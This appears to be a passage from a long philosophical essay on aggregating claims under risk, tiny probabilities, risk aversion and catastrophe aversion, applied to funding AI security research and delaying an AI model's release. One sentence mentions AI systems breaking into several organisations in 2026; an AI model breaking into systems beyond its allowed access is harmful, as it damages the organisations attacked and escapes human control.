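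Frick doesn't want to abandon the New Yorkers. According to Francis, he treats individual claims as only one part of morality and thinks the good of saving many more people can outweigh them. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, objects that if total well-being can outweigh individual claims, then enough headaches can outweigh a death. Frick could answer that deaths add up in this way but headaches don't. But Francis points out that Frick would then need a separate theory of limited aggregation under risk, which is what the ex ante approach was supposed to supply.

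### Judging by who will die

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, takes the ex post approach. On Francis's account of his argument, nobody can know in advance whom a lottery will kill, but the victims will be real people, so each of them already has a strong claim. Eight hundred claims against death then outweigh Ted's claim.

However, about a hundred of the 100 million vaccinated children will die, and they too have claims against death. If the disease is too mild to be relevant to a death, the other children's claims do not count, and vaccination is wrong even though it is the best bet for every child. If the disease is bad enough to be relevant, 100 million cases of it can outweigh the deaths, so the objection works only for milder diseases, or against people who refuse to aggregate at all. According to Lazar, such reasoning would also forbid many construction projects, and treating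 minor ailments with money that could save even one life.

An ex post theorist can reply that what actually happens to the children matters more than their prospects did, or that people withdraw their claims against a risk when the whole package is good for them. The second reply would justify the vaccine, but it doesn't help when the package is slightly bad for everyone. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a million people, one of whom will die of a disease. A pill would save that person but make everyone who takes it nauseous, and each would rather run the one-in-a-million risk than be nauseous. The pill is therefore in nobody's interest ex ante, but judged ex post, withholding it lets one person die to spare the others some nausea. The 200 million users in the release-delay case are in a similar position, since the delay would cost each of them $2 for safety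 worth $1, valuing a life at $10 million.

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents small chances of grave harm as a dilemma for contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. If people may object based on the harm they end up suffering (ex post), most public policy becomes hard to justify. If they may object based only on the risk they face beforehand (ex ante), it is unclear how the theory differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

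### Why Curran treats the ten patients

Arthur, the philanthropist in Curran's case, can save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that saves fifty lives in expectation, by halving a one-in-a-million risk to 100 million people. Curran argues that everyone who rejects full aggregation should favour the patients, whether they judge claims ex ante or ex post. (Her target is longtermism, since most attempts to help people in the far future also give each of them only a tiny improvement in prospects.)

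Ex ante, each patient's claim is far stronger than any resident's, so comparing claims one by one clearly favors the patients. If Arthur accepts limited aggregation, the residents' claims count only if they are relevant, and Harry's duty to cross the road suggests that they aren't. Curran adds that nobody will experience the sum of 100 million small changes in prospects, just as nobody on a late train experiences the sum of everyone's lateness.

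Harry's case may not prove that much. Suppose ten million people each had to cross a road, at a one-in-a-million risk of being killed, to save the child. About ten of them would die. Each would have a duty to cross if she could save the child alone, but nobody should organise a rescue that needs all ten million. Headaches never add up to a death as these risks do, so a test designed for headaches may be unreliable for risks.

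Curran would probably accept the point about the ten million people, because she agrees that such risks add up ex post when they are independent. We can see how by using Steuwer's method of listing the residents by their fates, as "the first person to die", "the second person to die" and so on. If the AI risk struck each resident separately, about a hundred would die if Arthur treated the patients, and about fifty if he funded the research. There would almost certainly be a seventy-fifth person to die if he treated the patients, and almost certainly not if he funded the research. That person's claim would be nearly as strong as a patient's, and about fifty people would have such claims, so Arthur should then fund the research.

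But the AI catastrophe would kill either all 100 million residents of the country or none of them, so there is no outcome in which only fifty or a hundred die. A seventy-fifth person would die only if everyone did, and the research lowers the probability of that by one in two million. Curran therefore counts 100 million claims against death and discounts each by 99.99995%.

| | If residents' risks were independent | With correlated risks |
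|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, no aggregation | patients | patients |
| Ex ante, limited aggregation | patients | patients |
| Ex post, no aggregation | research, if numbers break ties | patients |
| Ex post, limited aggregation | research | patients |

The last verdict in the table is the most surprising, because a limited aggregationist could try to add the discounted claims together. Curran thinks this would disrespect the patients. With independent risks, Arthur could tell them that helping them would mean letting about fifty other people die. With correlated risks, he would have to let them die knowing that almost certainly nobody else would have died if he had saved them. She thinks the expected number of deaths matters only as a guide to what will probably happen, and that it is a bad guide when the risks are correlated.

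The size of the catastrophe does not affect this reasoning. Even if it threatened all eight billion people alive, so that the research would save four thousand lives in expectation, Arthur should still treat the ten patients.

### Volcanoes and flight paths

Curran considers the objection that some real catastrophes are much likelier than one in a million. She replies that the claims are weak however large the initial danger is, because an intervention reduces it so little, and people can't reliably control the far future. She allows exceptions, such as leaving money in trust, which can benefit later generations with high probability. She also concedes that if future people will be badly off, their claims may deserve extra weight. Her reply is less useful against AI safety measures that protect people now, since some of them might greatly reduce a substantial risk.

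Another objection concerns the order of the steps. If Arthur first asked whether one person's death is relevant to another's, and only then discounted for probability, the residents' claims would all count and the research would win. Curran answers with the example of a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but pass over an island whose one inhabitant would run a tiny risk of a plane falling on her. If relevance comes first, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant to her death and the airline may never use the route, however small the risk, a result that discounting first avoids.

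Curran finds a different example harder. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. A government can either make the city safe or pay to treat one dying patient, Donald. Protecting the city saves five thousand lives in expectation, and most people think the government should do it, but the reasoning that favoured Arthur's patients also favours Donald. Curran concedes that this conclusion would be hard to accept. She suggests that officials should justify a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of each project separately. Natural disasters are common enough that such a programme can be expected to save somebody eventually, and officials can appeal to that person's claim.

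Some AI safety measures would qualify under this reply. AI systems broke into several organisations in 2026, so a programme to prevent break-ins will very probably protect someone. A programme to prevent a single catastrophe that would kill everyone may never help anyone, and people who think governments should still pay for it will find the reply inadequate. Curran shares some of their discomfort. She thinks a plausible theory should support saving the man on the railway track and also permit spending on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

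### Francis's lotteries

Francis reaches the opposite verdict on a similar choice, in which a rescuer can either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand risk that all eight million New Yorkers will die together. Francis would protect the New Yorkers. His argument starts with a pair of lotteries meant to show what is wrong with the ex post approach.

In the Fair Lottery, 99 million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. In the Unfair Lottery, Ted holds 99 million of the 100 million tickets and nobody else takes part. In each case a rescuer can either stop the lottery or prevent another 99 million people from each breaking a finger. If a broken finger is too minor to count against an almost certain death, the rescuer should stop the Unfair Lottery to save Ted. An ex post theorist has to say the same about the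 Fair Lottery, because it has the same 99% chance of killing someone.

If only Bill takes part, with a single ticket, his risk is one in 100 million, and the rescuer may surely prevent the broken fingers instead. People drive others with broken fingers to hospital, even though roughly one car trip in ten million in the United States ends in a fatal injury, sometimes to a pedestrian. The broken fingers are therefore relevant when weighed against Bill's claim alone, but the ex post theorist treats them as irrelevant when 99 million people are in the same position as Bill.

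Francis thinks this violates the separateness of persons, which he formulates as the *Individualist Restriction on Claims*. Under this principle, the strength and relevance of a person's claim can't depend on how many equally strong claims it competes with, as long as there is at least one. They also can't depend on whether helping her would help others. If the fingers count against one Bill, they must count against 99 million people like him.

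Otsuka could answer that the Fair Lottery contains one very strong claim, which belongs to whoever will die. Francis asks who that is. If it is Bill, then either he also has a very strong claim when he plays alone with the same ticket, or his claim gets stronger because other people are in danger. The first option would mean that nobody may drive to hospital, and the restriction rules out the second. The same argument applies to every other player, and none of them faces a 99% risk.

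The restriction also applies to correlated risks. Nearly everyone agrees that the eight hundred New Yorkers in the original lottery should be saved over Ted, so each New Yorker's claim against a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death must be relevant to Ted's certain death. Under the restriction, her claim would be just as relevant if she alone faced that risk, or if all eight million faced it together. Francis concludes that a small risk of a harm is always relevant to the certainty of the same harm. On this view, correlation makes no difference, and Arthur should fund the research because it would save fifty lives in expectation, while the alternative would save ten.

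The argument depends on the restriction, which an ex post theorist can reject. She can say that 99 million tiny risks matter differently from one because together they make a death almost certain. Francis accepts that this is consistent, but he thinks she would have to give up the best explanation of why headaches can't outweigh a death: each headache has to be compared with the death on its own.

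### Three kinds of strength

Under the restriction, a New Yorker's small risk of death has to be strong enough to count beside Ted's certain death, but Bill's small risk has to be too weak to stop a broken finger from counting. Francis solves this puzzle by distinguishing three things philosophers have called the strength of a claim.

| Kind of strength | Its role | How Francis measures it | For a tiny risk of death |
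|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | how much the claim adds to the total, if it counts | expected loss | very small |
| Relevance-retaining | how well it resists exclusion by stronger claims | worst harm the person might suffer | very great |
| Irrelevance-making | how well it excludes weaker claims | expected loss | very small |

He calls the resulting theory the *Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View*. A claim counts if the worst harm its holder might suffer is serious enough compared with the largest expected loss any one competing claimant faces. The rescuer then adds up the expected losses of everyone whose claim counts and chooses the option that prevents the larger total.

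In the Unfair Lottery, Ted's expected loss is almost a whole life, so the broken fingers don't count against it. In the Fair Lottery, each player's expected loss is at most a hundred-millionth of a life, so the fingers do count, and 99 million of them outweigh the death. The vaccine is also permissible, because a child who gains on balance has no claim against it.

There is a reason to measure strength in two ways, though it may seem suspicious to use whichever gives the right answer. Someone who might die has something serious at stake, so others shouldn't ignore her. But when she will almost certainly be fine, having that stake doesn't entitle her to have everyone else's smaller losses ignored.

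### Migraines and an unnamed death

Francis acknowledges a drawback of his view. Suppose that one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless a rescuer intervenes, and that the rescuer can instead spare everyone in Texas a migraine. If a life is valued at $10 million, the risk to each of the roughly 39 million Californians is worth about 26 cents. That is far too little to exclude migraines from consideration, so his view implies that the rescuer should prevent the migraines if there are enough Texans. But if the Californian were identified, it implies that she should save him however many Texans there were.

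Joe Horton thinks this disqualifies any theory of limited aggregation. He finds it bizarre to give a named person's life absolute priority over trivial harms and then let the same harms outweigh an unnamed person's life. He also argues that people attracted to limited aggregation want to prevent deaths rather than headaches, whether or not they know who would die.

In reply, Francis asks whether people really object to such trades. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, according to one estimate. In-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy, so if their manufacture pollutes in proportion, it kills between 100 and 330 people a year. It isn't obvious that airlines should remove the screens. But if making the screens released a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would be much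 stronger. Francis thinks this is because each person with the allergy has a powerful complaint, while no single victim of air pollution does.

The example shows that people react differently to named and unnamed victims, though they may just find it easier to ignore deaths they can't picture. Francis offers it only to show that the intuition against such trades is less secure than it looks. He says anyone who still can't accept the verdict about the migraines should give up his restriction.

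On Francis's view, whether the developer may release also depends on whether it knows who would die. In the earlier variant, the developer had to wait because thirty named residents would otherwise die. If it knew only that thirty of the 300 million residents would die, each resident's risk would be one in ten million, and the view would permit release. A developer that wanted to release would therefore have a reason not to find out the names.

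Even when people are named, the risk they seem to face can depend on which name is used. In another of Francis's cases, a virus will kill Superman, and the rescuer knows that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. Superman faces certain death, but Clark and Bruce each seem to face a 50% risk. The choice of description can determine whether other people's claims count. Francis proposes describing people so that the risks match their own assessments. That works only when the rescuer and the people in danger have the same information, and a company and its users often don't.

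### Lazar's compromise

Lazar looks for a rule that handles four kinds of case. Many small risks of death should be able to outweigh one large risk of death. No number of headaches should outweigh a high risk that a particular person will die, but enough headaches should outweigh a very low risk of death. People should be able to take such low risks repeatedly, even if someone will eventually die.

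Simply multiplying by probabilities doesn't work. Suppose that Xavier has a 99% chance of dying without treatment, and that there is a 10% chance that a billion other people will all get a headache. A doctor can treat either Xavier or the others. We score saving Xavier at a million and preventing a headache at 1, and we ignore the headaches whenever Xavier needs saving. Treating Xavier has an expected value of 990,000. But there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the others need treatment and Xavier doesn't, and then preventing the headaches counts for a billion. Treating the others therefore has an expected value of a million, so by this method the doctor should leave Xavier to a nearly certain death.

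Lazar instead asks how much risk one person would have to bear to prevent the harm that everybody else can expect. He imagines two terrorist attacks that would each kill a hundred people on average, one in an airport and one in a subway station. More people pass through the subway station, so each runs a lower risk, but a bystander's duty to take risks to stop the attack seems the same in both places. He therefore compares one person's prospects, judged ex ante, with the total harm to others, judged ex post.

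In Lazar's first version, Hybrid MSC I (for "Maximise Satisfaction of Claims"), a person has a protected claim until the harm to others is great enough that she would have a duty to bear the risk herself. If Xavier had a duty to accept a 50% risk of death only if this would prevent at least a hundred expected deaths, a rescuer would have to help him even when she could prevent 99 expected deaths instead. Lazar finds that too wasteful. In Hybrid MSC II, claims lose their protection as soon as relevant harms to others outweigh them, and if no protected claims are left, the rescuer does whatever has the best expected result. Under this rule she would prevent the 99 expected deaths, and Arthur would fund the research.

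Unlike Francis, Lazar lets the total harm to a group decide whether one person's claim deserves protection. But his rule also has the uncomfortable implication that enough headaches can outweigh the death of one unknown person among a billion. He advises people who can't accept this to adopt the ex post approach and explain why a long series of small risks is permissible when a single act with the same total risk is not. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes another mixture, in which people can object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they have to live under.

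### A risk of one in a thousand

The risks in most of these examples are very small. Suppose instead that a safety measure lowered every living person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. With eight billion people, that would prevent eight million expected deaths.

If the only cost were the $2 inconvenience of a month's wait, the measure would be easy to justify. At $10 million per life, each person's extra safety would be worth $10,000. Even someone who valued it at a hundredth of that would gain $98 by waiting, so nobody would have an ex ante claim against the measure, and the other approaches would support it too. At the same value per life, a measure that costs each user $2 is in every user's interest if it lowers her risk of death by more than 1 in 5 million.

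The dispute would continue if the same money could save ten dying patients. People who compare claims one by one would still save the patients, since certain death is worse than a one-in-a-thousand risk of it. Limited aggregationists would have to decide whether the risk is relevant. It equals the risk of about ten thousand car trips, using Francis's figure, and at that level it is no longer clear that Harry would have a duty to cross the road. If he could permissibly refuse, the eight billion claims would count and would easily outweigh those of the ten patients.

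Curran's ex post argument is harder to apply here. There would still be a 99.9% chance that the measure made no difference to whether anyone died, so an official couldn't honestly tell the patients that she expected to save someone else. The argument depends on a point at which a chance of saving people becomes an expectation of saving them, and that point is hard to identify.

### The extra month under three rules

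In the release-delay case, the answer depends on which rule the developer uses. The figures below value a life at $10 million.

| Rule | Claims for waiting | Claims against waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante limited aggregation | 100 million non-users, $1 each | 200 million users, $1 each | release |
| Curran's ex post method | 300,000 possible deaths, $1,000 each | 200 million users, $2 each | wait, if $2 is irrelevant beside $1,000 |
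| Francis's view | 100 million non-users, $1 each | 200 million users, $1 each | release |

Ex ante, a user loses $2 of convenience and gains safety worth $1, so she has a claim worth $1 against waiting. A non-user gains the same safety without losing any convenience. All these claims are equally strong, so none of them excludes the others, and waiting fails by $100 million. Francis's view gives the same result, because no non-user has a large enough expected loss to exclude a user's claim. Both rules match the cost-benefit total here, much as James feared, and all three favor waiting if a life is worth more than about $13.3 million.

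Under Curran's method, the attack would produce 300,000 claims against death. The extra month makes each of those deaths less likely by 1 in 10,000, so each claim is worth $1,000. If a $2 claim is irrelevant beside a $1,000 one, the users' claims don't count and the developer must wait. If it is relevant, the users' claims outweigh the others, $400 million to $300 million.

A $2 loss is a five-hundredth of $1,000, which suggests it is irrelevant. Voorhoeve's test gives a less clear result. A user who refused to pay $2 to spare a stranger a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death would be refusing to save lives at $20,000 each. Refusing seems wrong if the stranger is in front of her. But a good health charity can give someone fifty more years of life for $5,000, or $100 per year, and most people think donating is optional.

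Under Curran's method, the result also depends on how many people would die together. If the danger were bad medical advice that killed users and other residents one at a time, the extra month would almost certainly save about thirty people, and each of their claims would be worth nearly $10 million. If the danger were an attack that would kill all 300 million residents, and the extra month reduced its probability by 1 in 10 million, the month would again prevent thirty expected deaths. But each claim against death would be worth only $1, so the users' $2 would count and the developer should release.

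## Very small probabilities, repeated risks and aversion to catastrophe

The rules applied to the extra month differ on whose claims count, but all of them measure a risk by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. Critics think this method goes wrong for tiny probabilities and for catastrophes. It also leaves open whether to judge repeated risks one at a time or together.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

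In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She gets $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4), so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay everything she owns to play once, although only one game in 64 pays more than $100. Bostrom's story of Pascal's Mugging raises a similar problem. A stranger asks Pascal for his money and promises to use magic to help quadrillions of orphans in return. However sure Pascal is that the man is lying, the stranger can name a number of orphans large enough to give paying the higher expected value.

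Bradley Monton responds to both in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) by treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested this in a letter of 1714. Supporters have chosen very different thresholds. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. Monton's is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

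Regulators call a risk *de minimis* when it is small enough to ignore, and often set the threshold at a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. In 1986 the US Food and Drug Administration approved two dyes for cosmetics after estimating their lifetime cancer risks at no more than 1 in 19 billion and 1 in 9 million. A court overruled the agency the next year because Congress had banned cancer-causing colour additives with no exception for slight risks.

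*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) argues that no such threshold belongs in a theory of how to choose. Lundgren and Stefánsson draw partly on Martin Peterson, who asked why anyone should ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. Peterson concluded that the limit must be vague, but thought a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion was clearly below it. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that this depends on how many people face the risk. In a population of 10²⁰, a risk of 1 in a trillion would kill 100 million people.

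If the threshold depends on the number of people, someone has to decide which people to count. Suppose a risk of 1 in a million is negligible for a town of 10,000, where the chance that anybody dies is 1%. If a thousand such towns each ignore it, ten people will die on average, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. The principle therefore treats a nearly certain death as negligible when each town applies it separately. If it is applied globally instead, a regulator assessing one chemical has to predict every later exposure and every other chemical that people will introduce, which is work that thresholds are supposed to save officials.

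The dilemma is a good reason not to treat a threshold as a moral principle. An official with a thousand files still needs some way to set most of them aside, and she would avoid the worst mistakes by first multiplying each risk by the number of people exposed.

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) tries to save the de minimis principle by ignoring possibilities that would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. A particular lottery ticket winning is improbable but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. Lundgren and Stefánsson raise three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), which Smith has since answered. Smith's version would be hard to apply to AI, because people who disagree about the risk of an unprecedented attack also tend to disagree about whether one would be abnormal.

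Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for rounding down to zero. It argues that evidence is often too coarse to support very small probabilities, which is true of AI risks. But an analyst who can't tell a probability of 1 in 10 million from zero may not be able to tell it from 1 in 100,000 either, and then rounding down is one guess among several.

### The same risk described in different ways

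A threshold can also lead to different conclusions depending on how someone divides up the outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game in which a random device picks a whole number from −1 up to a large maximum, and the player gets that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing. But if the maximum is high enough, every outcome is less likely than the threshold, so someone who ignores improbable outcomes has no outcomes left to consider.

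Beckstead and Thomas (2023) repair this with *tail discounting* in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Someone who uses it ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the two ends, except to break ties. If the threshold is 1 in a million, she sets aside the worst millionth and the best millionth of the probability and averages the rest. This gives a sensible answer in Pruss's game, but she still has to decide whose outcomes to rank.

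In the release-delay case, each resident's risk of death falls from 2 to 1 in 10 million. Both figures are below a threshold of 1 in a million, so an analyst who applies the threshold to each person separately finds no benefit. An analyst who applies it to the attack as one event finds that the probability falls from 2 to 1 in 10,000, which is well above the threshold, and counts the full benefit of $300 million (at $10 million per life).

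| What the threshold applies to | Threshold | Benefit of the extra month |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's risk of death | 1 in 1 million | $0 |
| The chance of the attack | 1 in 1 million | $300 million |
| The chance of the attack | 1.5 in 10,000 | $600 million |
| The chance of the attack | 3 in 10,000 | $0 |

In the third row, the month of testing brings the attack's probability below the threshold. The analyst then treats the remaining risk as zero and credits the testing with preventing all 60 expected deaths, although it prevents only 30. At the official US value of $14.2 million per life, the testing is worth nothing under the first row's description and $426 million under the second's. It costs $400 million, so the choice between those two descriptions determines whether its benefit exceeds its cost.

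Petra Kosonen accepts this kind of mismatch. In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, she points out that discounting for each person can give a different result from discounting for the whole population, and uses this to resist an argument that moves from what is better for each person to what is better overall. A public body has to choose between the two, and it has good reason to consider the risk to the whole population, because with a per-person threshold of 1 in a million it could ignore a lottery that was certain to kill 299 of the country's 300 million residents.

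### Chasing tiny chances of enormous value

Expected value favours many gambles that seem reasonable. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, one charity will certainly save one life and another has a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The second saves ten lives in expectation, and many people would support it. But the same reasoning favours a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a hundred trillion people over saving ten people for certain. Philosophers call a willingness to follow expected value however small the probability *fanaticism*, or *recklessness*.

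Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to stop trading probability for a larger reward. Someone on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and she accepts. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and she keeps accepting. After 50,000 swaps she has a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

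The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any good payoff that is certain.
2. Suppose that a slight fall in the probability of a payoff can always be outweighed by making the payoff large enough. Then some larger but slightly less likely payoff is better than the first.
3. Repeat this as often as necessary. A finite number of slight reductions will bring the probability down to any level above zero.
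4. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so a tiny chance of something enormous is better than the certainty of something good.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to be *timid*, which means denying the second step, or give up transitivity.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity also has implausible implications, although it looks like the obvious choice. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer can modify the machine to save 10,000 instead, with a 1% chance of a fault that leaves it saving only 999. That is surely an improvement. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After a thousand modifications, the machine saves nobody if the fault occurs and an astronomical number otherwise. If every modification was an improvement, a 9.9% chance of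 saving that many is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Some timid theories have to deny this conclusion, so they must deny that every modification was an improvement.

Timidity can also make decisions depend on irrelevant facts. One timid view puts an upper limit on how much value there can be. If people in remote galaxies have already lived extremely well, the universe may be close to that limit, in which case lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value.

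Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), concludes that we should accept recklessness because the alternatives are worse. Besides the problems with transitivity and trade-offs, he argues that people who refuse every such gamble must sometimes make a judgment they know they would reverse after learning more, no matter what they learned.

But recklessness gets stranger when infinite value is possible. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, points out that any chance of an infinitely good outcome would then beat any guaranteed finite good. Nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible, so a reckless person might have to spend her life pursuing it. Wilkinson himself argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that humanity's future may have no defined expected value, because extreme possibilities can keep the average from settling on any number. If so, plain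 expected value theory ranks no real option above any other.

Ignoring small probabilities may not avoid these arguments either. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that doing so would not undermine longtermism. The extinction risk that many longtermists assume for this century is far above anyone's threshold for ignoring a probability. One donor or one law makes only a tiny difference to that risk, but a threshold that ignored such differences would also imply that most people should not vote.

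We can choose in the release-delay case without settling any of this. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is larger than many that governments already regulate, and 300,000 deaths is a finite and imaginable loss.

### Weighting the worst outcomes

Someone can take small probabilities seriously and still think that averaging is too relaxed about bad outcomes. Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula is

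REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where REU is risk-weighted expected utility, u is the utility of an outcome, and p is the probability of the better one. The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, the chance of the better outcome counts for less than its probability.

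A common example of a risk function is r(p) = p². Suppose a rescuer can save ten people for certain or take an even chance of saving nine or eleven. The gamble saves ten on average, but its risk-weighted value is 9 + 0.25 × 2, or 9.5, so she should save the ten.

With more outcomes, the formula becomes

REU = Σ [r(P≥x) − r(P>x)] × u(x)

where P≥x is the probability of getting x or something better, and P>x is the probability of getting something better than x. When r(p) = p², this has a simple interpretation. It is the average result of running the gamble twice and keeping the worse result each time.

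In the release-delay case, the probability of the better outcome, no attack, is 0.9998 if the developer releases now and 0.9999 if it waits. Squaring these gives 0.99960 and 0.99980, so waiting improves the weighted probability by about 2 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. The attack would do $3 trillion of harm (300,000 deaths at $10 million each). The month's delay is therefore worth about $600 million, more than its $400 million cost.

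Much milder risk aversion would be enough. If r(p) = pᵏ, the benefit is about k times $300 million, so the measure passes when k is more than 4/3. Someone with k = 4/3 would value an even chance of $100 at about $40.

The weighting also treats correlated and independent risks differently. If the danger were bad medical advice that killed people one at a time, about 60 people would die without the extra month and about 30 with it. The death toll would nearly always be close to those averages, so running the gamble twice and keeping the worse result would change little. The month would be worth about $313 million and would fail the cost-benefit test.

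It is less clear who should be averse to the risk. The value of a statistical life already reflects people's own fear of dying, so doubling the value of each resident's safety would count that fear twice. The calculation above assumes that a social planner is averse to losing 300,000 people at once. Suppose all 300 million residents used the assistant, and a month's delay cost each of them $1.50 but gave them safety worth $1. Everyone would prefer release, but the planner would double the total safety benefit from $300 million to $600 million and choose to wait, because that exceeds the $450 million cost. This violates Harsanyi's third premise, that society should prefer what everyone prefers. Defenders of the planner have to argue that a national catastrophe is worse than the sum of the residents' own risks.

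Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's theory doesn't escape the devil's deals. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, but the devil can make up for that by multiplying the payoff by another million, unless utility has an upper limit.

### When risk aversion favours extinction

Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather than Delaying It?* (2024) that risk aversion may lead a person to spend less on preventing human extinction, rather than more. Risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and a long future full of misery would be worse than extinction.

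In an invented example, extinction has a value of 0. Survival has a 20% chance of leading to a wonderful future worth 1,000, a 70% chance of a mediocre one worth 10, and a 10% chance of a terrible one worth −1,000. The expected value of survival is 107, but its risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² is −142, which ranks it below extinction. Removing a 1% risk of extinction likewise raises the expected value by about 1 but lowers the risk-weighted value by almost 1.

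The result depends on the scores and on how likely the terrible future is. Someone who puts its chance at one in a thousand gets a positive value for survival even with this r. Still, a longtermist can't cite risk aversion as a reason for caution without first estimating how bad a surviving world might be. The argument doesn't apply to the extra month, since the attack would not cause extinction.

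### Aversion to many deaths at once

A *catastrophe-averse* person thinks one accident that kills a thousand people is worse than a thousand accidents that kill one each. This differs from Buchak's risk aversion, which applies only when the outcome is uncertain. Even if 300,000 people were certain to die, a catastrophe-averse person could still count their deaths as more than 300,000 times as bad as one death.

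Even slight catastrophe aversion has a large effect when there are so many victims. Suppose the badness of n deaths is proportional to n raised to some power, with a single death still valued at $10 million.

| Power | Benefit of the extra month |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | $85 million |
| 1 | $300 million |
| 1.03 | $438 million |
| 1.1 | $1.06 billion |

Some regulators have built a strong aversion to catastrophe into their rules. A Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous chemicals requires an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times less likely. The yearly chance of an accident can be at most 1 in 100,000 for ten or more deaths, and 1 in 10 million for a hundred or more. Extending the same rule to 300,000 deaths gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 90 trillion. Both options in the release-delay case far exceed that limit, so the guideline can't be used to choose between them.

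Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion conflicts with sharing risks fairly. Suppose there are two options: Ann certainly dies, or Ann and Bob each face an independent 50% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Many people think the second option is fairer, but it has a 25% chance of killing both. Someone who always prefers more equal risks therefore has to accept a greater chance of many deaths.

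The public may not be averse to catastrophe. Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed experiments and surveys in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017) and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. One reason may be that people like options that offer some chance that nobody dies. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), people chose between programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one programme meant 400 certain deaths and the other a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would, 78% took the gamble. But when other participants read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to the same gamble. Because this preference reverses with the wording, it is a weak basis for a national rule that gives catastrophes either more or less weight.

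### Repeating an acceptable risk

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that two common beliefs are inconsistent with each other. One is that it is wrong to cure many people's headaches instead of saving someone's life. The other is that it is acceptable to expose someone to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit, for example by driving a friend to the airport or serving her raw fish.

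In his main example, a patient has swallowed a poison that will give him a headache and then kill him. One antidote is certain to save his life but leaves the headache. The other cures both, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

1. You may give one patient the second antidote.
2. If you may give it to one patient, you may give it to any number of patients, one after another.
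3. If you give it to enough patients, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die and that the rest will lose their headaches.
4. So you may make that result nearly certain.
5. If it is wrong to bring about a result, it is wrong to make it nearly certain.
6. So you may cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving a life.

The conclusion contradicts the first belief. Unlike Norcross's similar argument about driving for headache tablets, this one doesn't depend on outcomes being rankable as better or worse, so people who reject such rankings have to answer it too.

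Most people will want to deny the second step. Parfit thought that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not if we take it a very large number of times. Dougherty calls this a mistake when the risks are independent. Whether you should go home on Tuesday to check the gas depends on what might happen that day, not on how often you failed to check last year. He allows an exception when the risks affect one another. If each extra child in a small lifeboat doubles its chance of sinking, whether a third child may board depends on the two already there.

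Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, replies that the second step is ambiguous. It can mean that, for each patient, you may give that patient the risky antidote, or that you may give it to all of them together. The first reading follows from the permission to treat one patient, but the argument depends on the second. Permissions don't always combine in this way. If firing a gun at someone has a one-in-four chance of causing serious harm, firing at two people raises the chance to nearly one in two. Permissions can also fail to combine when no risk is involved, as when two harmless acts would together break a promise.

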